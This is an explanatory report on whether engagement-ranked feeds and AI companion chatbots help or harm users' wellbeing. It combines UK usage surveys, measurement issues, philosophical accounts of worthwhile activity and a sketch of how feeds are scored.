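# How recommender and companion AI systems affect users' worthwhile activities and wellbeing

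## What recommender and companion systems are, and what is being asked about them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or films, for each user. The resulting stream is called a feed. A companion system is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether its maker built it for that or sells it as a general-purpose assistant. The companies that run these systems often tune them to raise engagement, which means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether this use is good for users, partly because the evidence is patchy and partly because people who seem to be arguing about one question are answering several different ones.

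Recommender systems grew out of the collaborative filtering software of the 1990s, which suggested to each person what similar users had liked. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) distinguishes them from search engines, which need a query to return results. It also warns against treating "recommender system" and "social media" as synonyms. A social media platform includes a recommender, but its effects also depend on its layout, its buttons and what its users post. Most studies of social media and wellbeing cannot separate the recommender's effects from those of the other features, so their results are about platforms as a whole.

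### One evening

Suppose a woman gets home from a late shift, watches short videos on her phone for an hour, and then talks with a chatbot companion for half an hour before bed.

A short-video app opens on a clip and shows another with each swipe, without the user searching for anything. To pick the clips, the software uses the content of the videos, the context (such as the time of day or the clip now playing) and what the company holds about the user, including details they have supplied, settings they have changed and a record of what they did on earlier visits. That record grows quickly because every clip they finish or abandon adds to it. The software narrows an enormous stock of videos to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, scores each one largely on how the user is likely to react, and shows those with the highest scores.

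Advertising pays for most apps of this sort, so the longer people watch, the more ads the app can show. Elsewhere the link between engagement and income is looser. A subscription service needs subscribers to keep paying, and an extra hour of use tonight may or may not make that more likely. Stray and colleagues observe that current designs handle such long-term outcomes poorly. Even in apps funded by advertising, a separate recommender with a different objective often picks the ads. Some news publishers run recommenders without aiming to profit from them.

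The chatbot has less information about her behaviour but far more of what she says about herself. Its input is what she types and whatever its operator has kept from earlier conversations. In a trial with British adults, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) supplied this kind of memory by having a second model summarise the facts, preferences, emotions and advice already given in each person's past chats. They added the summary to the instructions the chatbot received before it replied.

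A companion system determines the reply itself, including its wording, its warmth and whether it ends with a question that invites another answer. A feed can contain only what somebody has already made, whereas a companion writes new text for each user. The company usually sets the companion's character, though sometimes the user does. On Character.AI, the site studied in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people can browse chatbots that other users have made, from romantic partners to mentors and therapists, or create one by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour. Companion apps usually earn their money from subscriptions, with a free version to attract users, and some also carry advertising. General-purpose assistants sell subscriptions too, mostly by promising help with practical tasks.

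### How many people use them

Her hour of video is fairly ordinary. UK adults spend an average of four and a half hours a day online, according to *From apps to AI search* (2025), a research summary by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. They spend 51 minutes a day on YouTube, not counting viewing on a television set. Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026) also gives a figure of 51 minutes a day, but for viewing at home across all video-sharing platforms, including on television sets. YouTube accounts for 41 of those minutes. Both 51-minute figures include videos that people searched for or subscribed to as well as those that a recommender put forward, so they are upper limits on time with the feed.

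Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports from a survey of 7,533 people aged 16 and over that 89% of adult internet users use at least one social media platform. Only 49% of these social media users now post, share or comment, compared with 61% in 2024, although a change of method means the trend is only indicative. Children aged 8 to 14 spend an average of almost three hours a day online, including 48 minutes on YouTube and 45 on Snapchat.

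Half an hour with a companion is less typical, at least on dedicated platforms. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) puts the average session worldwide at 3.5 minutes. It puts UK visits at between 46 million and 91 million a month, and the width of that range shows how rough such estimates are.

But most people who look to AI for company do not use a dedicated platform. In 2025 Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had sought companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported at least some such use (the base given in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*), 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% had used products made specifically for companionship. Each person could name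 several products.

Other surveys give different numbers. Ofcom found in autumn 2025 that 54% of adults used AI tools and that 12% of those users did so for conversational purposes, which comes to about one adult in 15. Growth in use cannot explain why this is lower than the 33% that Kirk and colleagues found, because Ofcom asked later. The difference in wording probably explains it, since someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get through a bad week belongs in the 33% but might not think of that as conversation. Kirk and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and its members may well use AI more than the general public does. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in December 2025, in which 31% of regular users of language models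 used them for personal and emotional support. That question was broader, because it counted help with decisions, and the 31% is a share of regular users rather than of all adults.

The most recent figures come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published in November 2026. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of people aged 11 to 17 had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

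The labels people give their chatbot use are an uncertain guide to how many have a companion. When Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 American users of Character.AI to pick one main reason for using it, 11.8% picked companionship. Yet 51.0% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot freely. The 51.0% probably overstates attachment, because some of this is role play in which a boyfriend is a character in a story. The 11.8% probably understates it, because users could pick only one reason. The 33% in the UK survey is perhaps best read as the share of people who used AI for emotional purposes at least once in a year. The 4% who do so daily are a closer guide to how many people have anything like a companion.

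### Measuring engagement and wellbeing

Engineers use "engagement" to mean a count of behaviour. A company optimises for engagement when it ranks items by the probability that a user will share them or linger over them, which doesn't require asking the user anything. This meaning can be confused with the everyday sense of the word, which describes an experience. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their chatbot in the everyday sense, on a scale from "boring" to "engaging". A user could find a chatbot engaging in this sense but seldom open it.

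Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. There is little consensus on a fuller definition, so researchers measure parts of it, mostly by asking people. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks survey respondents four questions, which they answer on a scale from 0 to 10. One is about how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, and two are about mood (how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday). The fourth, which is closest to the subject of this report, is about the extent to which they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". Statisticians call this question eudemonic, meaning that it is about purpose and functioning more than pleasure. The ONS advises against adding the four answers together because each measures something the others don't.

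In the last quarter of 2025, only 3.9% of adults gave a score of 4 or below on the worthwhile question, and 4.9% did on life satisfaction, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026). A study of the general public will therefore mostly include people who think their lives are going reasonably well, and may provide little information about the few who do not.

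Researchers who study companions rely more on scales from psychology and medicine. Kirk and colleagues used the UCLA-8 scale for loneliness, the Lubben-6 for social connectedness, the PHQ-GAD-4 for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the WHO-5 for general wellbeing. Loneliness is a feeling, while the Lubben items are mostly about how many relatives and friends a person sees or can call on, so someone can score high on connectedness and still be lonely. Kirk and colleagues also recorded mood immediately before and after conversations, which can detect an improvement that is gone by the next morning. Zhang and colleagues used six items covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Neither team included a direct counterpart to the ONS question about worthwhile activity, so a finding that companions leave "wellbeing" unchanged may not show whether people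 think their time is well spent.

### Reading an experiment

Zhang and colleagues found that people who mainly used Character.AI for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users. Using a chatbot this way might have lowered their wellbeing. But people with smaller social networks were also more likely to want a chatbot for company, and having few friends lowers wellbeing by itself. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish these explanations.

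A randomised experiment can test whether a treatment causes a change, because researchers assign people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, temperament, number of friends and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform and compare them with users who carry on.

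Imagine such an experiment with 2,000 users of a video app, 1,000 in each group. After a month, those who carried on average 7.5 for life satisfaction, which was the UK average in early 2026 according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Those who stopped average 7.7. To compare results across scales of different lengths, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, σ, which is the typical spread of scores among the people in the study. If σ is 2 points here, then

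effect size = (7.7 − 7.5) ÷ 2 = 0.1σ.

An effect of 0.1σ is small for any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who stopped would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person who carried on about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. By comparison, becoming widowed or unemployed is associated with an average drop of 0.7 points, or 0.35σ on the spread assumed here, according to the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026). An effect of 0.1σ matters more across a whole population. The same report describes the 0.2-point fall in average UK life satisfaction since 2019, which is also 0.1σ, as quite substantial.

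Chance matters a good deal at this scale. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 0.01σ to 0.19σ. With 100 in each group, it would run from −0.18σ to 0.38σ, and the researchers could not say whether stopping helped or hurt. An average gain of 0.2 points could also mean that everyone gained 0.2, or that one person in ten gained 2 points and the rest gained nothing.

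### Three questions about the same evening

In Ofcom's survey, 40% of online adults said they spend too long on their devices most days. They might have meant that what they watched was rubbish, that they should have been asleep, or that scrolling makes them miserable. Some of the children Ofcom interviewed used "brain rot" for both a kind of video and the feeling it leaves behind. In ordinary argument, people tend not to distinguish these complaints, but specialists sometimes do. For example, the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) has one chapter on harm to adolescents and another on wasted time.

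We can ask whether the time the woman spent that evening was valuable in itself, what it replaced, and how it changed her wellbeing.

Suppose the videos were slapstick, and she laughed at them and forgot them. The hour had some value on a view that counts only pleasure, but almost none on a view that prizes understanding or achievement. After a late shift she would otherwise have lain on the sofa, so she gave up very little, and her life satisfaction is unchanged. In the half hour with the chatbot, she talked about her father's illness and found words for something that had troubled her for weeks, which most people would call time well spent. Her mood rose. But she used to ring her brother at that hour, and if the chatbot replaces those calls for a year, she may end up lonelier. A worthwhile conversation can therefore improve her wellbeing tonight but displace something better and reduce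 her wellbeing later.

Displacement and wellbeing are hard to separate in experiments because researchers measure a system's effect against whatever people do without it. Suppose an hour of video leaves a person's mood at 6 out of 10, lying on the sofa leaves it at 5, and dinner with friends leaves it at 8. The video then raises mood by 1 point for someone who would otherwise have been on the sofa, and lowers it by 2 for someone who would have been at dinner. If half the participants in a study were of each kind, the average effect would be −0.5, while a study of isolated people could find a benefit from the same videos. Kirk and colleagues were making this sort of comparison when they suggested that daily emotional conversations with AI might displace more beneficial activities rather than do direct harm.

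An activity's value can also differ from its effect on wellbeing. Suppose the woman's neighbour gives up his own hour of video to learn the cello. He plays badly and knows it, and for the first few months he goes to bed more frustrated than he used to. An experiment that recorded only his mood would count the change as a loss. He might still give a higher answer to the ONS question about whether the things he does are worthwhile. Whether he would be right depends on what makes an activity worthwhile.

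## What makes an activity worthwhile

Philosophers would disagree about whether the neighbour's months of frustration with the cello are worthwhile. They are not if only feelings matter, but they may be if what matters is whether he gets what he wants. Some philosophers think that playing well is worth pursuing whatever he wants. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of self-interest along these lines into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. All three are about how well a whole life goes for the person living it, so on these theories an hour is valuable for what it adds to that life. Other philosophers have written more directly about activities, and psychologists have tried to measure some of what philosophers argue about.

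### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, but they have some trouble explaining what pleasure is. Parfit could find no quality common to satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. He suggested that these experiences count as pleasures because people want them while having them, a view he called preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. According to preference-hedonism, that preference made the state of mind he chose the better one for him.

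The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his 1974 book. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could make a customer feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside she would believe it was all really happening. A hedonist apparently has to advise her to plug in for life.

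Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality that other people have not constructed. In 1989 he added a case that involves no machine. Few parents would wish their child a happy life in which friends only pretended to admire her work and her husband had secret affairs, even if she never found out.

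Hedonists can reply that people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they are wary of giving up the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine that their present life was a simulation and choose whether to leave it. When he told them nothing about their real life, about half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore probably explains part of the reluctance Nozick relied on. But the other half would have left for a life they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how things felt.

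Nozick objected only to spending a whole life on the experience machine, which is a narrower conclusion than people sometimes suppose. He had no objection to using it for a while for pleasure.

### Getting what one wants

A desire theorist can easily explain what is wrong with the deceived child's life, since she wants real friends and does not have them. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's own life. Otherwise, someone who feels sorry for a sick stranger and wants him to recover would have a better life if he did, even if they never met again, which is implausible.

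If we add up all of these desires, an addiction can count as making someone's life better. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a very strong desire, every morning, for another injection. The person has an ample supply, so they can always satisfy this desire. Suppose that each satisfied desire counts for 10 points and the frustrated wish not to be an addict counts for −1,000. The sum breaks even after 100 mornings and is positive from then on.

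Parfit rejected that conclusion. He considered ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop, and that desire surely counts. He instead counted only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict already took the mornings into account when forming the preference not to be an addict. A global preference is one kind of reflective preference, which is what a person wants after thinking it over, rather than what they do from impulse or habit.

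In another of Parfit's cases, someone is choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. Parfit compares how strong her preferences would be after each choice. If she would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, then reading the play would be the better evening for her. People's lack of regret about how they spent an hour is therefore weak evidence that they spent it well.

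Global preferences can still be bizarre. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit supposed that the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead. A desire theorist seems forced to say that counting grass is better for him. Parfit thought it inadequate to reply that no such man exists, because anyone who agrees that such a man would be choosing something bad for himself has already abandoned the theory.

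In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Valerie Tiberius tries to allow for mistakes of this kind without appealing to anything outside a person's own psychology. She starts from values, which are more stable than desires and involve the emotions more deeply. A woman who values being a parent makes plans around her child, is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital, and considers her success as a parent when she judges how her life is going. On this theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of her own values. The values must suit her emotionally, she must be able to realise them together, and she must see them as making her life go well. Someone with anorexia who values thinness above all else is making a mistake because pursuing thinness damages her health, and eventually everything else she cares about.

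According to a review of Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, she concedes that the grass-counter's life could go well if his values fit together perfectly, although we can still ask whether counting suits his emotions or interferes with his other values. She also accepts, in an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, that a morally bad person could achieve wellbeing. These concessions seem reasonable in a theory of what is good for someone, as opposed to what is admirable. The practical drawback is that nobody can tell whether an hour of cello practice was good for the neighbour without finding out what he cares about, and even then several quite different lives might be about equally good for him.

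### Lists, capacities and achievements

Objective list theorists can easily explain why the grass-counter's activity is not worthwhile. They hold that certain things are good for people whether or not people want them, and counting grass is not one of them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated.

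Tiberius objects that such a list may contain nothing a particular person wants to pursue, which makes it unclear why he should care about wellbeing defined this way. Hedonists similarly argue that if knowledge would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue, its value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit replied that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge without any enjoyment might be worth little, and so might enjoyment of something worthless, while enjoying knowledge is worth a great deal. He did not commit to this composite view, but several of the accounts below resemble it.

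A bare list also doesn't explain why these things are on it. Perfectionists explain this by saying that the good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities, such as reason. Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), uses the experience machine to suggest what these capacities are for. People in the machine have false beliefs about their surroundings and never achieve any of their goals. Knowledge and achievement both connect people to reality, and Hurka thinks both are better when they have a complex structure.

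He gives what he calls an artificial but illustrative model. Each goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, is worth one unit, plus one more unit for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. Now arrange seven goals in a pyramid, so that four small goals serve two larger ones, which in turn serve one at the top. Each goal in the bottom row is worth 1 unit, each in the middle row is worth 3, and the top one is worth 7:

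(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 7) = 17 units.

Learning a piece on the cello has roughly this structure. The player works on bowing and fingering to get a phrase right, and on phrases to get the piece right. If he never manages to play the whole piece, the top goal no longer counts and the total falls to 10.

One might object that a pointless scheme could score highly if it were elaborate enough, and Hurka more or less accepts that it could. He sees no intrinsic value in people drinking Coke rather than Pepsi, but he thinks a difficult campaign to win market share can have significant worth. He adds that achieving something good is worth more than achieving something trivial that is equally difficult, which is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov.

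In a 2016 summary of her book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford, Hurka's former student, gives another reason for valuing difficulty. She argues that difficult activities are good because they exercise the will, which she counts as a characteristic human capacity alongside reason. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out with competence, that ends in some product. The product may be worthless, as with being on top of Mount Everest, but the process must be difficult, so someone who got there by helicopter would have achieved hardly anything. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying one's shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

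Bradford denies that her view would send us all back to washing clothes by hand, because we usually have better things to do, many of which are also difficult, such as raising a family. And plenty of people do bake their own bread when they could easily buy a better loaf. Her account has more trouble with the virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece with little effort and still seems to have achieved something. According to *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), the account gets some central cases wrong because it relies on the will alone, and an achievement may fully exercise any of several human capacities. This revision keeps her main idea and fits the virtuoso better.

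### Why play can have value

Games are a good test of these ideas because their products are plainly useless. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole, a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid easier methods, such as carrying the ball there by hand, and the golfer accepts them willingly because without them there would be no game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

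Hurka sees two sources of value in playing games. Good games are difficult, and he thinks difficulty is good in itself. Someone who plays for the love of the game also chooses it because it is difficult, and he counts loving a good thing for what makes it good as a further good. A professional who plays only for money would lack this second good.

John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka in the same symposium, argues that the main good in games is play itself, not achievement. In *Work, Play, Reality* (2024), Josiah Ober and Tasioulas give the example of factory workers who play an impromptu game of football in their lunch break, surely more for fun than for athletic prowess. They also doubt that chess or golf could replace work for most people, because a nurse or a plumber achieves something that others need. Hurka can accept much of this, since he already ranks useful achievements above equally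 difficult games. The lunchtime football is harder for him to explain, because it seems worth doing even if everyone plays badly and nobody tries very hard. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both Hurka and Tasioulas, partly on the ground that neither gives a satisfactory account of play.

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of play in which people take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, then stop caring about it when the game ends. He thinks much of the value of this play is aesthetic. For example, a chess player can enjoy the elegance of her solution, and a climber the grace of his movement. In a review of the book, Hurka agrees that games offer these experiences and that they have worth, but doubts that they contribute as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. Neither philosopher thinks an activity has to produce something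 useful to be worth doing.

### Practices and focal things

Chess is also the main example in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), where a child learns the game because an adult offers candy for playing and more candy for winning. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to value the particular kinds of analytical skill and imagination that chess demands, and cheating would then deprive the child of the chance to exercise them.

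Candy is an external good, like the money and prestige that adults may get from chess, because there are always other ways to get it. The internal goods of chess are available only through chess or something very like it. MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own internal goods and standards of excellence. Farming and architecture are practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are not. Beginners in a practice have to accept that others know better than they do, as the neighbour does when he hears how far his playing falls short.

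MacIntyre accepted that a practice could in principle be evil. He treated his account of practices as a first stage, to which he added an account of how a person's practices fit into a whole life and a tradition. So an activity's internal goods give a person a reason to take it up, but they do not determine how much of a life to spend on it.

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Albert Borgmann examined what people lose when machines supply things without effort. A wood stove warmed the house, gave the family a place to gather, and gave several of them tasks to keep it going, whereas central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann called things like the stove "focal things" and the regular, skilled commitment to them "focal practices", such as running or preparing and eating a meal together at home.

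One objection to Borgmann's view is that it is nostalgic, since somebody had to chop the wood and cook the meals, often without much choice. He wanted people to keep devices in the background and protect time for focal practices, not to give up central heating. This answers the charge that he was against technology, but it leaves open how the household work should be divided.

### Love and a worthy object

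Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, distinguishes meaning from both happiness and morality. She writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worth loving and do something about it, for instance by creating or protecting it. One of her examples of an activity that gives a life meaning is visiting a brother in hospital for a depressing hour. Another is practising the cello, which people may do out of love even if it takes more time than would be best for their own wellbeing. Markus Rüther, in *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, classifies her theory as a hybrid because it combines subjective engagement with objectively worthwhile pursuits.

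Wolf argues for the second half of her view with a case from Richard Taylor. The gods have condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, but they take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love stone-rolling more than anything else. Taylor thought this made Sisyphus's life a good one. Wolf suspects that the new Sisyphus is either deluded, because he sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or too dull to notice how futile it is. Wolf thinks it wouldn't help much if the stone also scared away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and Sisyphus didn't know, because he would have to care about the good he was doing.

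Wolf's answer to the question of who decides which things are worth loving is "No one in particular." She thinks people can improve their judgements by comparing experiences and remembering that they may be wrong. She expects that almost anything many people have valued for a long time is valuable, but she leaves open whether speed-eating contests and reality television are worth the time people give them. Much depends on how large a part an activity plays in someone's life, so it can be reasonable to do an occasional sudoku but not, she thinks, to build a life around sudoku.

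Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory theory of what objective value is. Daan Evers (2017) argues in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value* that the counterexamples to subjective theories give us no reason to require objective value. If Evers is right, we might explain what is wrong with Sisyphus's life in some other way, perhaps by the gods' tampering with his mind. Wolf's examples still make it hard to believe that loving an activity is enough to make it worthwhile.

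### When a score replaces a value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a setting can change a person's values. The person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or that they are still working out. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Their values are captured when the simplified version, exactly as given, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

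One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because the count was clearer than the value of art or friendship, and not because they had decided that steps mattered more.

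Nguyen accepts that value capture is often voluntary and has benefits. A defender of the Fitbit can say that John and Shelley bought it because they wanted the motivation, and that they probably did walk more. Nguyen also doesn't object to people using a step count as a rough guide, provided that every few months they ask whether it is making them feel better and drop it if it isn't. He objects when people stop asking, as he thinks they do once their values are captured. They then let the company that makes the watch decide what matters to them, and the company can measure only what is easy to count across millions of users.

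Value capture is a problem for theories that use people's own desires or values as the standard. John and Shelley were doing very well by the standard they had adopted. Tiberius could reply that chasing steps interfered with their other values, such as friendship, but that reply works only as long as they still have those values.

### Psychological needs and a sense of purpose

Psychologists have looked for experiences that tend to accompany a good life. *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* (Mark Fabian, 2023) combines Tiberius's philosophical theory with several from psychology, including self-determination theory.

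Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, hold that everyone has three psychological needs. Autonomy means acting willingly, which people can do while depending on others. Competence means being effective at what one does. Relatedness means caring about others and feeling that they care in return. Researchers usually measure these needs with questionnaires, such as the 24-item Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale.

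In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971), Deci paid one group of students to solve puzzles, and those students afterwards spent less of their free time on the puzzles. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments. Rewards for doing, finishing or excelling at a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, while positive feedback increased it by 0.33. Deci and Ryan argue that payment makes people feel controlled and praise makes them feel competent. The experiments support the claim that these feelings affect motivation, but they don't show that a good life requires feeling competent and free from control.

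Surveys bear more directly on wellbeing. *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures* (Chen et al., 2015) surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose psychological needs were better satisfied had higher wellbeing, whether or not they said they particularly wanted those needs met. This seems to fit an objective list theory better than a desire theory. But the finding is a correlation, and cheerful people may rate their friendships, abilities and lives more highly.

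The ONS question about worthwhile activity is a single-item measure of eudaimonic wellbeing. Psychologists also use longer scales, such as the widely used set from Carol Ryff's *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?* (1989), which measures autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, good relationships, purpose in life and self-acceptance. In *Leading a Meaningful Life at Older Ages*, Steptoe and Fancourt (2019) used the ONS question with 7,304 people aged 50 and over in England. Those who gave higher ratings had stronger relationships, were less lonely, spent more time with others and watched less television. Higher ratings also predicted better health and social life four years later. Causation could run both ways, since illness can prevent people from doing things they find worthwhile.

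It is uncertain how far such scales measure anything distinct from feeling good. *Different Types of Well-Being?* (Disabato et al., 2016) found a correlation of 0.96 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in a sample from 109 countries, after allowing for measurement error. People who feel happy therefore tend to report purpose and growth too. But the two kinds of wellbeing could still be distinct, just as height and arm length are distinct though closely correlated. An evening spent practising the cello or visiting someone in hospital might raise one kind of wellbeing and lower the other.

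### Flow, and absorption without challenge

In the 1970s, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players and surgeons about why they did difficult things for their own sake. Many described a state of complete absorption, which he called flow. People in flow stop thinking about themselves and lose track of time. Flow tends to occur when a person has clear goals, gets immediate feedback and faces a challenge that stretches their skill without exceeding it. People become anxious if the challenge is too great and bored if it is too small.

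To study flow in daily life, researchers signal people at random moments and ask what they are doing, how challenging it is, how skilled they feel and what mood they are in. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure*, did this with 78 workers for a week. The workers generally reported better experiences when challenge and skill were both high. Most of those moments came at work, yet the workers were more motivated during leisure. Keller and Bless (2008), in *Flow and Regulatory Compatibility*, tested the role of challenge more directly in an experiment with a version of Tetris. Players whose game adapted to their skill were more absorbed than those whose game was much too easy or too hard.

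An activity can produce flow without being worthwhile in Wolf's sense. A safe-breaker may well experience flow, and Csikszentmihalyi accepted that people can find it in harmful activities. People can also experience a similar state without the challenge that flow involves.

In *Addiction by Design* (2012), Natasha Dow Schüll describes Las Vegas slot-machine gamblers who talked of entering a "machine zone" where nothing else mattered. One told her she played to stay in the zone, not to win. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon et al., 2018) studied this kind of absorption with simulated slot machines. Players became more absorbed in games that let them bet on many lines at once, which often celebrate a payout smaller than the stake. Gamblers with more symptoms of depression tended to report more absorption, perhaps because it gave them a rest from their own thoughts.

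People can also use a feed without really paying attention. In *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"*, Baughan and colleagues (2022) gave 43 people a modified Twitter app for four weeks and occasionally asked them, while they were using it, whether they were paying attention. Eighteen of them said at least once that they weren't really doing so. This happened less when the app sorted posts into lists and marked how far they had already read, both of which gave them a stopping point.

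Flow and the absorption people feel while playing slot machines can look alike on a questionnaire, because in both cases people forget themselves and lose track of time. But a cellist who hears a wrong note can use it to play better next time, while a slot-machine player gets constant feedback and has no skill to learn from it. Researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring absorption alone, so they also need to ask about challenge and skill.

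The table turns each account into a question about one hour of someone's time.

| Account | Question about the hour |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | How good did it feel? |
| Desire fulfilment (Parfit's global version) | Considering their life as a whole, would the person want it to contain hours like this? |
| Value fulfilment (Tiberius) | Did it help the person succeed at what they care about, without undermining their other values? |
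| Objective list | Did it contain knowledge, beauty, good parenting or anything else on the list? |
| Perfectionism (Hurka) | Did the person come to understand something, or reach a goal through a complex series of steps? |
| Achievement (Bradford) | Was it difficult, and did the person carry it through competently? |
| Play (Suits, Tasioulas, Nguyen) | Did the person do it for the fun or the struggle, whatever it produced? |
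| Practices (MacIntyre) | Did it offer a good that the person could get only by learning to do this kind of thing well? |
| Focal practices (Borgmann) | Did it call for skill and attention and bring people together, or did a device simply deliver the result? |
| Meaning (Wolf) | Did the person love what they were doing, and was it worth loving? |
| Value capture (Nguyen) | Who set the measure of success, and does the person ever reconsider it? |
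| Self-determination theory | Did the person act willingly, feel capable and feel connected to others? |
| Flow | Were the goals and feedback clear, and did the challenge match the person's skill? |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing | Did it add to the person's sense of purpose or growth? |

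## How feeds are ranked, for engagement and for other goals

Engineers mostly rank the items in a feed for engagement, because an app can record it as it happens. Some companies also factor in survey answers and quality ratings, and researchers have built feeds that people steer by describing what they want or the values they hold.

### From a stock of videos to a feed

When someone swipes to the end of the videos already on her phone, the app asks the company's servers for more. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe what happens next on one of China's largest short-video platforms:

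1. Software gathers candidates, narrowing billions of videos to several million.
2. A model predicts how this user would respond to each candidate, including how long she would watch and whether she would like or share it. The model represents her tastes by an embedding, which is a long list of numbers inferred from her past behaviour.
3. The software combines these predictions into one score per video, using weights that the company sets to suit its business goals.
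4. It sorts the videos by score and sends the top 10 to 20 to her phone.
5. The app logs what she does with each of them.
6. The company periodically updates the model with the logged responses, which then affect what she sees on later visits.

The feed on X (formerly Twitter) has a similar design. According to *x algorithm*, xAI's published description of the code, the feed draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the site, and one model ranks them all together.

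In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take an action, such as finishing the video, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. A weight can be negative, so a predicted "not interested" can lower the score.

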